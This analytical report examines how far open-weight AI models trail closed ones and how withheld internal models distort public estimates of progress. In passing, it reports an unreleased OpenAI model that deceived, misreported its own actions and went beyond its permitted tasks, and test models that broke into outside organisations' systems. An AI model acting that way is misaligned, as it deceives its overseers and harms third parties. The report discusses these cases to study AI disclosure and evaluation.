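In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The estimate uses a version of the ECI for cyber skills, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months on an unrelated test with questions about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

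The two studies tested different models on different tasks, and their ranges overlap, so they don't establish that the cyber gap widened between July and October. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. A lag of this type also depends on the timing of releases, because it grows by a month every month until a follower's new release catches up with a later frontier model.

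A paper by Anthropic researchers makes the gap look smaller. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as having strong capabilities for building complete exploits without human help, like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The two models may not be equally good at this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a rival with weaker safeguards. The comparison is still useful because it measures the lag from an announcement. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so a lag measured from public releases would have to start with some other model.

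### From release lag to true lag

All the index estimates compare only public models. Epoch AI cautions that its estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models may be too low, because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The estimate can be corrected for this.

Suppose that the leader's model first reaches a capability level inside the company on date L, and that the follower's does so on date F. The true lag is F − L. If the leader waits for a holding time h₁ before releasing its model and the follower waits for h₂, the public sees the two releases on dates L + h₁ and F + h₂. The release lag is therefore

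(F + h₂) − (L + h₁) = (F − L) + h₂ − h₁,

and rearranging gives

true lag = release lag + h₁ − h₂.

If a follower releases its model 7 months after the leader, and the leader held its model for 5 months before release and the follower for 1, the true lag is 7 + 5 − 1 = 11 months. The true lag can also be shorter than the release lag. If the release lag is 4 months, and the leader held its model for 1 month and the follower for 4, the true lag is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 month. The two lags are equal when both developers hold their models for the same length of time.

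The same formula applies to averages, so a trend in the average release lag can be misleading. Imagine that followers are always 8 months behind and always hold each model for 1 month before releasing it. If the leaders' holding time rises from 1 month to 4, the release lag falls from 8 months to 5. Outsiders would think the followers were catching up, but the leaders would just be taking longer to release their models. AISI's figures fell by 2 or 3 months at a time when some companies were restricting their strongest models. Followers may have been catching up, but release dates alone cannot establish that.

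The formula works only if both companies have released a model at the level in question. If the leader never releases one, there is no release lag to correct.

### Documented holding times

Companies rarely publish the date a model finished training. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, which it released about seven months later. The first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 was released 14 months after GPT-4. If its developer released it one month after training ended, the two models finished training about 20 months apart.

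In a more recent case, Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and the version that customers could use to 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. OpenAI must have had the model before announcing it, so the holding time was probably longer than this gap, unless OpenAI improved the model in between and only the April version matched the published scores. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 nine months after o3's release but 13 months after its announcement.

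Epoch AI's data give xAI's Grok 3 a publication date in February 2025 and a version date in April, 51 days later. This gap does not necessarily mean that the public had to wait for the model, because the April date is for the version offered to software developers through xAI's programming interface, and a company may open a chat service to the public before it offers such an interface. For most other recent models the two dates are the same, which shows that the company announced the model on the day it went on sale, but not how long the company had already been using it.

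Information about how long companies hold models before release also becomes public selectively. Outsiders know how long OpenAI held o3 because it announced the model early, and how long it held GPT-4 because it chose to mention a training date. Both cases may be atypical, and both come from one company. Epoch AI's data contain no training dates for the open-weight models that followed. If closed leaders held their models for 4 to 7 months, as these two cases suggest, and makers of open-weight models held theirs for up to 3 months, a release lag of 4 months would correspond to a true lag of 5 to 11 months.

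## Models known to exist but withheld from release

Some companies have announced or admitted to having a model, then withheld it from customers for months or for good. These cases are the most direct evidence of what is missing from the public record.

### The "hidden frontier" argument

Delaney and Acharya argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that the most capable AI systems increasingly sit inside companies, where the public and the government cannot see them. Every major model spends months in testing and refinement before release, which they accept as ordinary practice. But as models become able to do the work of engineers and researchers, a company gains more by keeping its best model to itself, because selling it would give competitors the same tool. Delaney and Acharya therefore expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, and think companies may never release some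 important systems.

Delaney and Acharya worry mainly about security. If dangerous abilities appear first in internal models, a spy who steals one of those models gets the abilities months before anyone can buy them. A saboteur could also corrupt a model that helps to train its successors. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require more information about companies' most capable internal systems, and to test models earlier in development. They also see a benefit in delaying release, since security firms with early access could fix software before attackers get an equally good model.

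The first step of the essay's argument is well supported by how long OpenAI held GPT-4 and o3 before release. The prediction of a widening gap is less certain. It depends on whether exclusive use of a model is worth more to a company than the revenue from selling it, and a company that needs to pay for chips may not be able to wait. The essay also does not distinguish between hiding a model's existence and advertising what a model does while refusing to sell it. Its leading example, an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in a mathematics contest, is a case of the latter.

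### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In 2025, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, required 35 out of 42 points. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35, according to three former medallists it had asked to mark the answers. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Google's claim is better supported because the contest's own coordinators marked its answers.

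Both models solved five problems and failed the sixth. Five perfect answers earn 35 points, which was exactly the gold threshold. One very hard problem is enough to explain why both companies got this score, although it looks like selection.

Several models already on sale did much worse when MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new contest problems, gave them the same six questions. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, well below the 19 needed for bronze, even though the testers selected the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Anyone judging by released models would have thought that AI was short of a bronze medal in the same week that two companies announced gold.

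Some of that 22-point gap came from the way the testers used the models. Huang and Yang, two researchers outside Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, and they reported that it then solved five of the six problems. They did this after the contest and without official marking. If they are right, a public model could already perform at gold level, but its users had not yet found out.

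OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025 but withheld its Olympiad model, which Delaney and Acharya said would stay unreleased for months. That month, Google sold its subscribers a faster variant of Deep Think that reached only bronze level on the Olympiad problems in Google's own tests. It gave the gold-level version to a small group of mathematicians. The public heard about the stronger models within days but could buy only weaker ones.

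Nobody outside the companies knows how many other developers tried. The problems become public as soon as the contest ends, so any company can run its model on them and not report a disappointing score. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did report a silver-level result. But after two announcements of gold, a large American developer that scored 28 points would have had little to gain from publishing. A developer that reported nothing might instead have scored 35 too late to make news, or never have run the test.

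### Late or disappointing models

In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it didn't. In July a user of Chatbot Arena posted screenshots of a model with that name, which disappeared from the site after about 30 minutes, when the user had completed only one test. On 11 August the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis had suggested Google might have shelved the model. On 30 September a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company no longer planned to release it, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

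Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, on the same day. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* infers that the company had preferred to concentrate on the new generation. In August, SemiAnalysis had placed Google eighth among AI laboratories on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, whereas Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's score on that index. This pattern would fit Google withholding Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was too weak, or skipping it because the next model happened to be ready soon. Without a score for Gemini 3.5 Pro, outsiders can't tell which happened, or how much of Google's apparent jump from eighth place was progress made in the preceding months on unreleased models.

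The Business Times notes that Google's own announcement showed Argon behind its rivals on some measures, including two of the four coding benchmarks the company chose to include. Google at first offered the model only to selected cybersecurity partners and gave no date for wider release. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) records that Google had released it to developers and businesses by the middle of October, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

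Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training, and published results that put it ahead of GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Meta did not release the model that year. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth and that some staff doubted it was good enough to justify a release. If that report was accurate, customers would have been wrong to infer from the published scores that Meta was withholding an exceptional model.

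The evidence about DeepSeek's R2, the expected successor to DeepSeek-R1, is thinner still. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the company hoped to release it by May, and the Financial Times reported in August that attempts to train it on Huawei's chips had failed. DeepSeek had not announced R2, which may therefore have been an unfinished training run rather than a withheld model.

### Safety restrictions

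Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public had already heard of the model in late March, when Fortune reported on draft Anthropic material in an unsecured data store. The benchmark results came out with the April announcement.

GPT-6.1 Astra differed in that the stated problem was its alignment, meaning how faithfully a model keeps to what its users and developers intend, rather than its capabilities. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model after internal alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, misreported what it had done in some tests, and tended to go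 beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model was otherwise an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, writing better and handling complex jobs with less help. An outsider who took the missing release as a sign that OpenAI had failed to build a more capable model would have been wrong. However, these judgments of the model's abilities are OpenAI's own, and it published no scores to check them against.

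Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model's respect for its limits and its persistence on hard tasks. If that trade-off is common, developers who withhold models that fail an alignment standard will keep capable models out of the public record more often than weak ones, even without setting a limit on capability. One cancelled release isn't enough to show how common the trade-off is.

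OpenAI soon filled the gap by launching GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In OpenAI's results, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to reuse the shelved model's base for later versions, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra. The Astra series now skips from 6 to 6.2, while the cheaper Sol series includes a 6.1. This numbering could suggest that a model is missing, but companies also skip version numbers for other reasons.

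### OpenAI's mathematics model

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and gives unusually exact dates. The company had been training the model since 28 August, set it to work on the problem on 1 September and had a proof on 5 September.

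A month later, the model was still unreleased. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was "working to responsibly release the model", and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI gave no date. In mid-November, the company's most recent mathematical result still came from an unreleased model, though possibly not the same one.

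OpenAI says it began the work behind the announcement after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumours were about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that they had made a breakthrough on 15 August, after almost a year's work using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Their result concerned a related set of equations, and they rushed to publish it once they learned what OpenAI had. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had typed into Codex. OpenAI says that nobody looked at their work, but that it cannot rule out some benefit from de-identified user data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether researchers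 can trust such tools with unpublished work. The dispute could also affect disclosure, because scientists who fear that their drafts will leak have a reason to publish early.

A proof is better evidence about an unreleased model than a benchmark score, because outsiders can check it without using the model. OpenAI supplied a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

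The result shows that OpenAI had a system able to solve the Navier–Stokes problem with extensive computing and staff guidance. Even a flawless proof would not show what one copy of the model can do alone. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, copies of the model that worked at once and exchanged messages. When Navier–Stokes began to look promising, OpenAI's staff moved agents to it from other problems. They also passed useful ideas between groups and replaced the model with a more fully trained version during the work.

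Readers also need to know how often the system failed. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results and disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, which is only a rough guide to the success rate because one group can contain several results and some of the proofs had no computer check. Few announcements of AI results include any count of attempts. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

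OpenAI took much longer to announce its next major result. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another prize problem. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models had produced the proof on 9 September, 47 days earlier. OpenAI said it was waiting for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. That explanation accounts for 37 of the 47 days and is believable, since the written proof is 1,147 pages long.

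Five outside physicists whom OpenAI had chosen said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the model's written proof, and published about a million lines of Lean code. They did not publish the proof, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported two days later that nobody had given a reason. The blog post *Getting Access* complains that the group was still keeping it secret on 19 November. Outsiders could therefore use the code to confirm that the model had succeeded, but could not learn how.

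Announcements can also cluster because one prompts another. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. Hours later a Stanford mathematician announced a rival draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had used no AI and had shown it privately to colleagues months before, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The timing of the announcements is therefore very weak evidence of who finished first. AI companies that hold finished results could easily announce them close together too, making it look as if they had finished at about the same time.

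### When security incidents became public

Some evidence about unreleased models became public because something went wrong. In 2026, several companies found that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. Outsiders may wait some time to hear about an event that a developer would prefer not to advertise.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems three days after the attack ended. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure covered incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Engadget credits a newspaper for its information about Google.

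| Developer and incident | Date of event | Date it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Australian health database | Unclear | By 29 September 2026 | Australian government, by one press account |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Meta, outside systems | Unclear | Summer 2026 | Meta |
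| Google, three companies | Unclear | September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal |

The row for the Australian database combines two accounts that probably describe the same incident. Rai reports that an experimental OpenAI model accessed the database, and Digital Trends reports that the Australian government found that OpenAI's agents had been active on government websites. The entry for Meta is based on Holz, who groups Meta's disclosure with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

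The delay was shortest in the case where a victim noticed the incident and disclosed it. Anthropic's earliest incident took at least three months to become public, and Anthropic made its announcement two weeks after Hugging Face's. The timing may be a coincidence, but a public scandal at one company gives others a reason to search their own records. OpenAI has said its continuing review could uncover more incidents, so the table is probably incomplete.

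Holz credits the companies for reporting what had happened, but writes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify it. This is slightly too strong for Hugging Face, which did discover the attack but could not establish from the outside which model was responsible or what else that model could do. When a model displays an ability only inside its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it.

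### Which hidden models outsiders hear about

The unreleased models described here became known because a company boasted about them, let a draft leak, missed a promised date or had to explain an accident. A mediocre model that nobody promised and that harmed no one has no comparable way of becoming known. The known cases are therefore a selected sample of hidden models, and one can learn little about the rest by counting them.

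Suppose a group of companies has 20 unreleased models, of which four are stronger than anything on sale and 16 are weaker. If outsiders hear about three of the strong ones and two of the weak ones, 60% of the unreleased models they know about are strong, although the true share is 20%. They would wrongly conclude that companies mostly withhold their strongest models. Outsiders would instead underestimate the share of strong models if companies carefully concealed dangerous models and let stories about failed ones leak.

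Known holding times are unreliable for a similar reason. If companies held half their models for one month and half for seven, the average would be four months. But if each hidden model had the same small chance of leaking in any month, a model hidden for seven months would be seven times as likely to leak as one hidden for one month. The leaked models would then have an average holding time of (7 × 7 + 1 × 1)/8, or about 6.3 months. This calculation does not apply to models that companies announce early, such as o3, because those models don't become known through leaks.

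A leak of all of a company's models would avoid some of these problems, because nobody would have chosen which ones to reveal. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, according to Delaney and Acharya. xAI was selling far fewer products than that. But many of the 52 may have been versions of the same few models, and the count is not enough to tell whether any of them was better than the Grok that customers could already use.

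## What outside testers and company risk reports reveal

Leaks and accidents reveal hidden models by chance, while outside testers with access to a company's internal models can look for them deliberately. These testers need the company's permission for that access and often for publishing their findings. Developers also write risk reports on their own systems, including some that customers have never used. This evidence fills gaps in the record of releases, but it is also subject to selection bias because companies largely decide who takes part and what gets published.

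### Four companies' internal models in early 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has published tests of AI models since 2023. Most of those tests covered particular models around the time of their release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered companies instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they had at the time, including the raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

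METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The company decided which private facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR chose the models by date, regardless of whether they had been released, so the assessment could include a model that a company never intended to sell.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws. The agents did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and what the companies told it about their own use of agents.

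These findings describe the four companies together, so readers can conclude only that at least one of them had a model able to do weeks of engineering.

### Two months between the test and the comparison

According to one summary of the exercise, none of the shared models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May 2026, the day METR published its report. METR's executive summary does not include this comparison. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show how far ahead the internal models were when METR tested them.

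The assessment window opened 92 days before the comparison date of 19 May and closed 64 days before it. The leading score on Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by 14 points a year, or about 3.5 points in 92 days and 2.5 points in 64. An internal model could therefore have been two or three months ahead of every public model when METR tested it, and level with the best of them by 19 May. A three-month lead in mid-March would have shrunk to about one month by then, or 1.2 points, which is too small for most tests to detect. Measuring a hidden lead would require comparing the internal models with the public record as it stood in March.

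Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the problem. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated that it had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Anthropic announced the model and its benchmark results in April. An equally good internal model would have been far ahead of the public record in mid-March but would have looked ordinary by 19 May. The model that Anthropic shared for the exercise may or may not have been the early Mythos Preview.

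The term "publicly documented" also covers models that were never on general sale, such as Mythos Preview. An internal model could match Mythos Preview and still be much more capable than anything ordinary customers could use.

METR's tests may have been too easy to reveal a moderate lead. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more, and the 95% range for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR thought the suite could still identify a much more capable model, but not measure its capability precisely. "Not significantly more capable" could therefore describe a model with a moderate lead.

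### What volunteering leaves out

METR describes the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice any time before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could redact or anonymise private facts, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

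Because developers have the right to leave silently, outsiders are in the position of the investors in Dye's model, who cannot tell a manager with no news from one with bad news. If a developer is not among the four, METR may never have approached it, or it may have declined, or it may have joined and left after seeing a draft. If six companies had joined and two had withdrawn because METR's private findings alarmed them, the public would have seen the same four names and had no reason to think the selection was favourable.

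METR did not report differences between the companies, which more directly limits what readers can learn about which developers have reached a given capability level. METR could have ranked the companies' models, since it was the only outsider to have seen models from four competitors within a month. But a company might not have volunteered if it expected to come last. METR writes that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design and many smaller judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That standard is reasonable if METR applied it to every claim, but the report is biased in the companies' favour if flattering claims of the same quality stayed in.

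The companies did give up some control. They had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements.

A similar selection affects METR's tests of individual models. METR's website lists 15 model evaluation reports up to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. METR did the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. METR says xAI has also given it access, but the list contains no report on an xAI model.

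METR could test the Chinese models without their developers' help because the models had already been released. Outside testers can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so they can test models from companies that don't agree only after the public can use them.

### Anthropic's unreleased models, August to October 2026

METR's next exercise was more detailed but covered only Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training records and staff surveys, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

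METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR judged that most of the speedup came from the company's use of AI in its own research.

The assessment also revealed how many models customers had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022.

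Anthropic had already disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That article appeared on 14 August, so the public learned of Model 2 within about six weeks after its training ended. If METR's report was the first public mention of the 2022 model, that model took about four years to become publicly known.

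Including unreleased models changed the estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's central estimate was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher figure to the inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend once the internal models are included.

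A simple example shows how a holding time can hide an acceleration. Suppose that a company's models start improving 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, and that it always waits four months before releasing a model. During the next twelve months, the first four months of releases come from the slower period and the remaining eight from the faster one. The releases improve at an average of

(4 × 1 + 8 × 1.9) / 12 = 1.6

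times the old rate. An outsider who dates progress by release would therefore underestimate the acceleration, even though the company had not withheld any model permanently.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later gains look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The rivals' figures may also have come only from released models, in which case they would miss recent internal progress of the kind that raised Anthropic's estimate.

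The index METR used is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's, and it measures tasks that are easy to check. Infobae notes METR's warning that the index might therefore exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

### Evidence that METR saw and the public did not

METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the public version included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

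Such a table is valuable even though its entries are blank. Winship and Mare's distinction between censored and truncated samples applies here. Readers who know that the company withheld a piece of evidence can at least ask what it might contain and how much the conclusion depends on it. In the spring exercise, METR removed several details that supported its main claims without noting each removal, so readers could not count the removals. Even with the table, the public has to trust METR's reading of data that METR found open to several interpretations.

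METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than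 "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it omitted that the estimate was almost 2 and quite uncertain. A developer that reports every figure near a threshold as "not yet" will appear to stay just below the threshold, even if some of its true results are above it.

The same comparison would be impossible for most companies, because no outsider has read a private version of their reports. Anthropic can look worse than a developer that publishes nothing, because there is more to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed the August document for revealing a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming, but noted that this praise assumed the company had not silently left out the worst.

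Earlier reports had other gaps. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but it did not extend this argument to stronger models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how staff used the models. The report gave readers summaries of the results.

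### Declaring that a threshold has been reached

Before a company can announce that a model has reached a capability threshold in its safety policy, it must have set a threshold, run a test able to detect the capability, and decided to publish the result. An announcement therefore doesn't by itself show that the company's models are more dangerous than those of companies that have announced nothing.

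Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. The first tests every model, detects the dangerous capability 80% of the time, and publishes 90% of what it finds, so it has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of announcing the capability. The second uses the same tests on only half of its models and publishes a quarter of what it finds, so its chance is 10% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25). The first developer will therefore appear about seven times as likely to build dangerous models.

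Silence from the first developer is also stronger evidence that it has no such model than silence from the second is. If each had a 40% chance of having one before anyone looked for an announcement, silence would lower the chance to about 16% for the first developer and only to about 38% for the second.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found that 4 of 13 companies both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Even if all 13 had built a model with the same dangerous ability, at most four could have announced it at release with test results to support the claim. The lack of a warning from the other nine was very weak evidence that their models were harmless.

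In Dye's model, chance determines which managers have information, but an AI developer can choose not to acquire it. If a positive test would bring burdensome duties, a company may prefer to test less, or to stop before a result becomes clear. It can then say truthfully that it has found no evidence of the capability, and a competitor that tests thoroughly and reports what it finds will look worse by comparison.

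Developers also differ in how much evidence they require before saying that a model has reached a capability threshold, and OpenAI has repeatedly done so on incomplete evidence. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its policy, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the August statement gave the public some information about the model's hacking ability nearly four weeks before anyone could buy it.

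Anthropic thought it plausible that its research had accelerated by a factor of more than 2, but reported that the factor had not yet reached 2. In this case it treated an unresolved question as a "no", whereas OpenAI prepared for a capability that it said it "cannot rule out". One example from each company does not establish a general policy, particularly as the two capabilities carry different risks and need different tests.

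The standard can have a large effect when tests are imprecise. Suppose a threshold is set at 85 points and a test can measure a model's true ability only to within 15 points. A developer that declares the threshold reached unless the test rules it out will do so at any score of 70 or more. One that waits for proof will do so only at 100 or more. If both companies' models score 80, the public will hear that one has reached the threshold and the other has not.

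Outsiders can disagree with a company about whether it has reached a threshold in its own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the policy and METR's November report and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy. A tally of formal declarations that day would have listed Anthropic as below the threshold.

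A developer that publishes neither a threshold nor a test leaves outsiders no comparable claim to dispute. METR examined DeepSeek's and Qwen's public models itself, but testing a released model cannot show what the developer knew before release or whether it has a stronger unreleased model.

### How limited access hides capabilities

A company can invite outside testers but give them too little access to find what they are looking for. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets testers examine the model's internal workings in full and train it further.

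The less access testers have, the more likely they are to miss an ability. A released model may refuse a dangerous request because of its safeguards, and testers who cannot switch them off may mistake the refusal for inability. Testers with black-box access can also struggle to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because they prompted it badly. Training the model further on similar tasks would help them find out. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access also reduces false alarms, because testers can repeat surprising results, but limits on access will mostly cause underestimates.

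Outside testers may also have too little time to find a capability. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Testers with so little time must rely on methods they have already built, which may not suit a new ability. If a report based on such a test mentions no dangerous capability, the short testing time may be part of the reason.

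If outside testers keep access to the same version of a model, they can repeat the developer's tests, which also prevents the developer from publishing only its best runs. Repeating the tests would remove some of the luck involved in choosing among hidden variants, but it would not reveal a variant that the developer never gave to the testers.

Even unlimited access would leave a gap between test results and behaviour in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel of Stanford University added that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to groups of agents. Claims about what thousands of cooperating agents can do inside a company are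 therefore among the hardest to check.

### What the law requires for unreleased models

Recent laws require developers to report on their systems, but mostly on risks and procedures. California's SB 53 requires developers to send regular summaries of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and exempts those summaries from public-records requests. The public receives a report when a developer releases a new model. A capable model that stays inside the company may therefore appear in a confidential summary long before it enters the public record, if it ever does.

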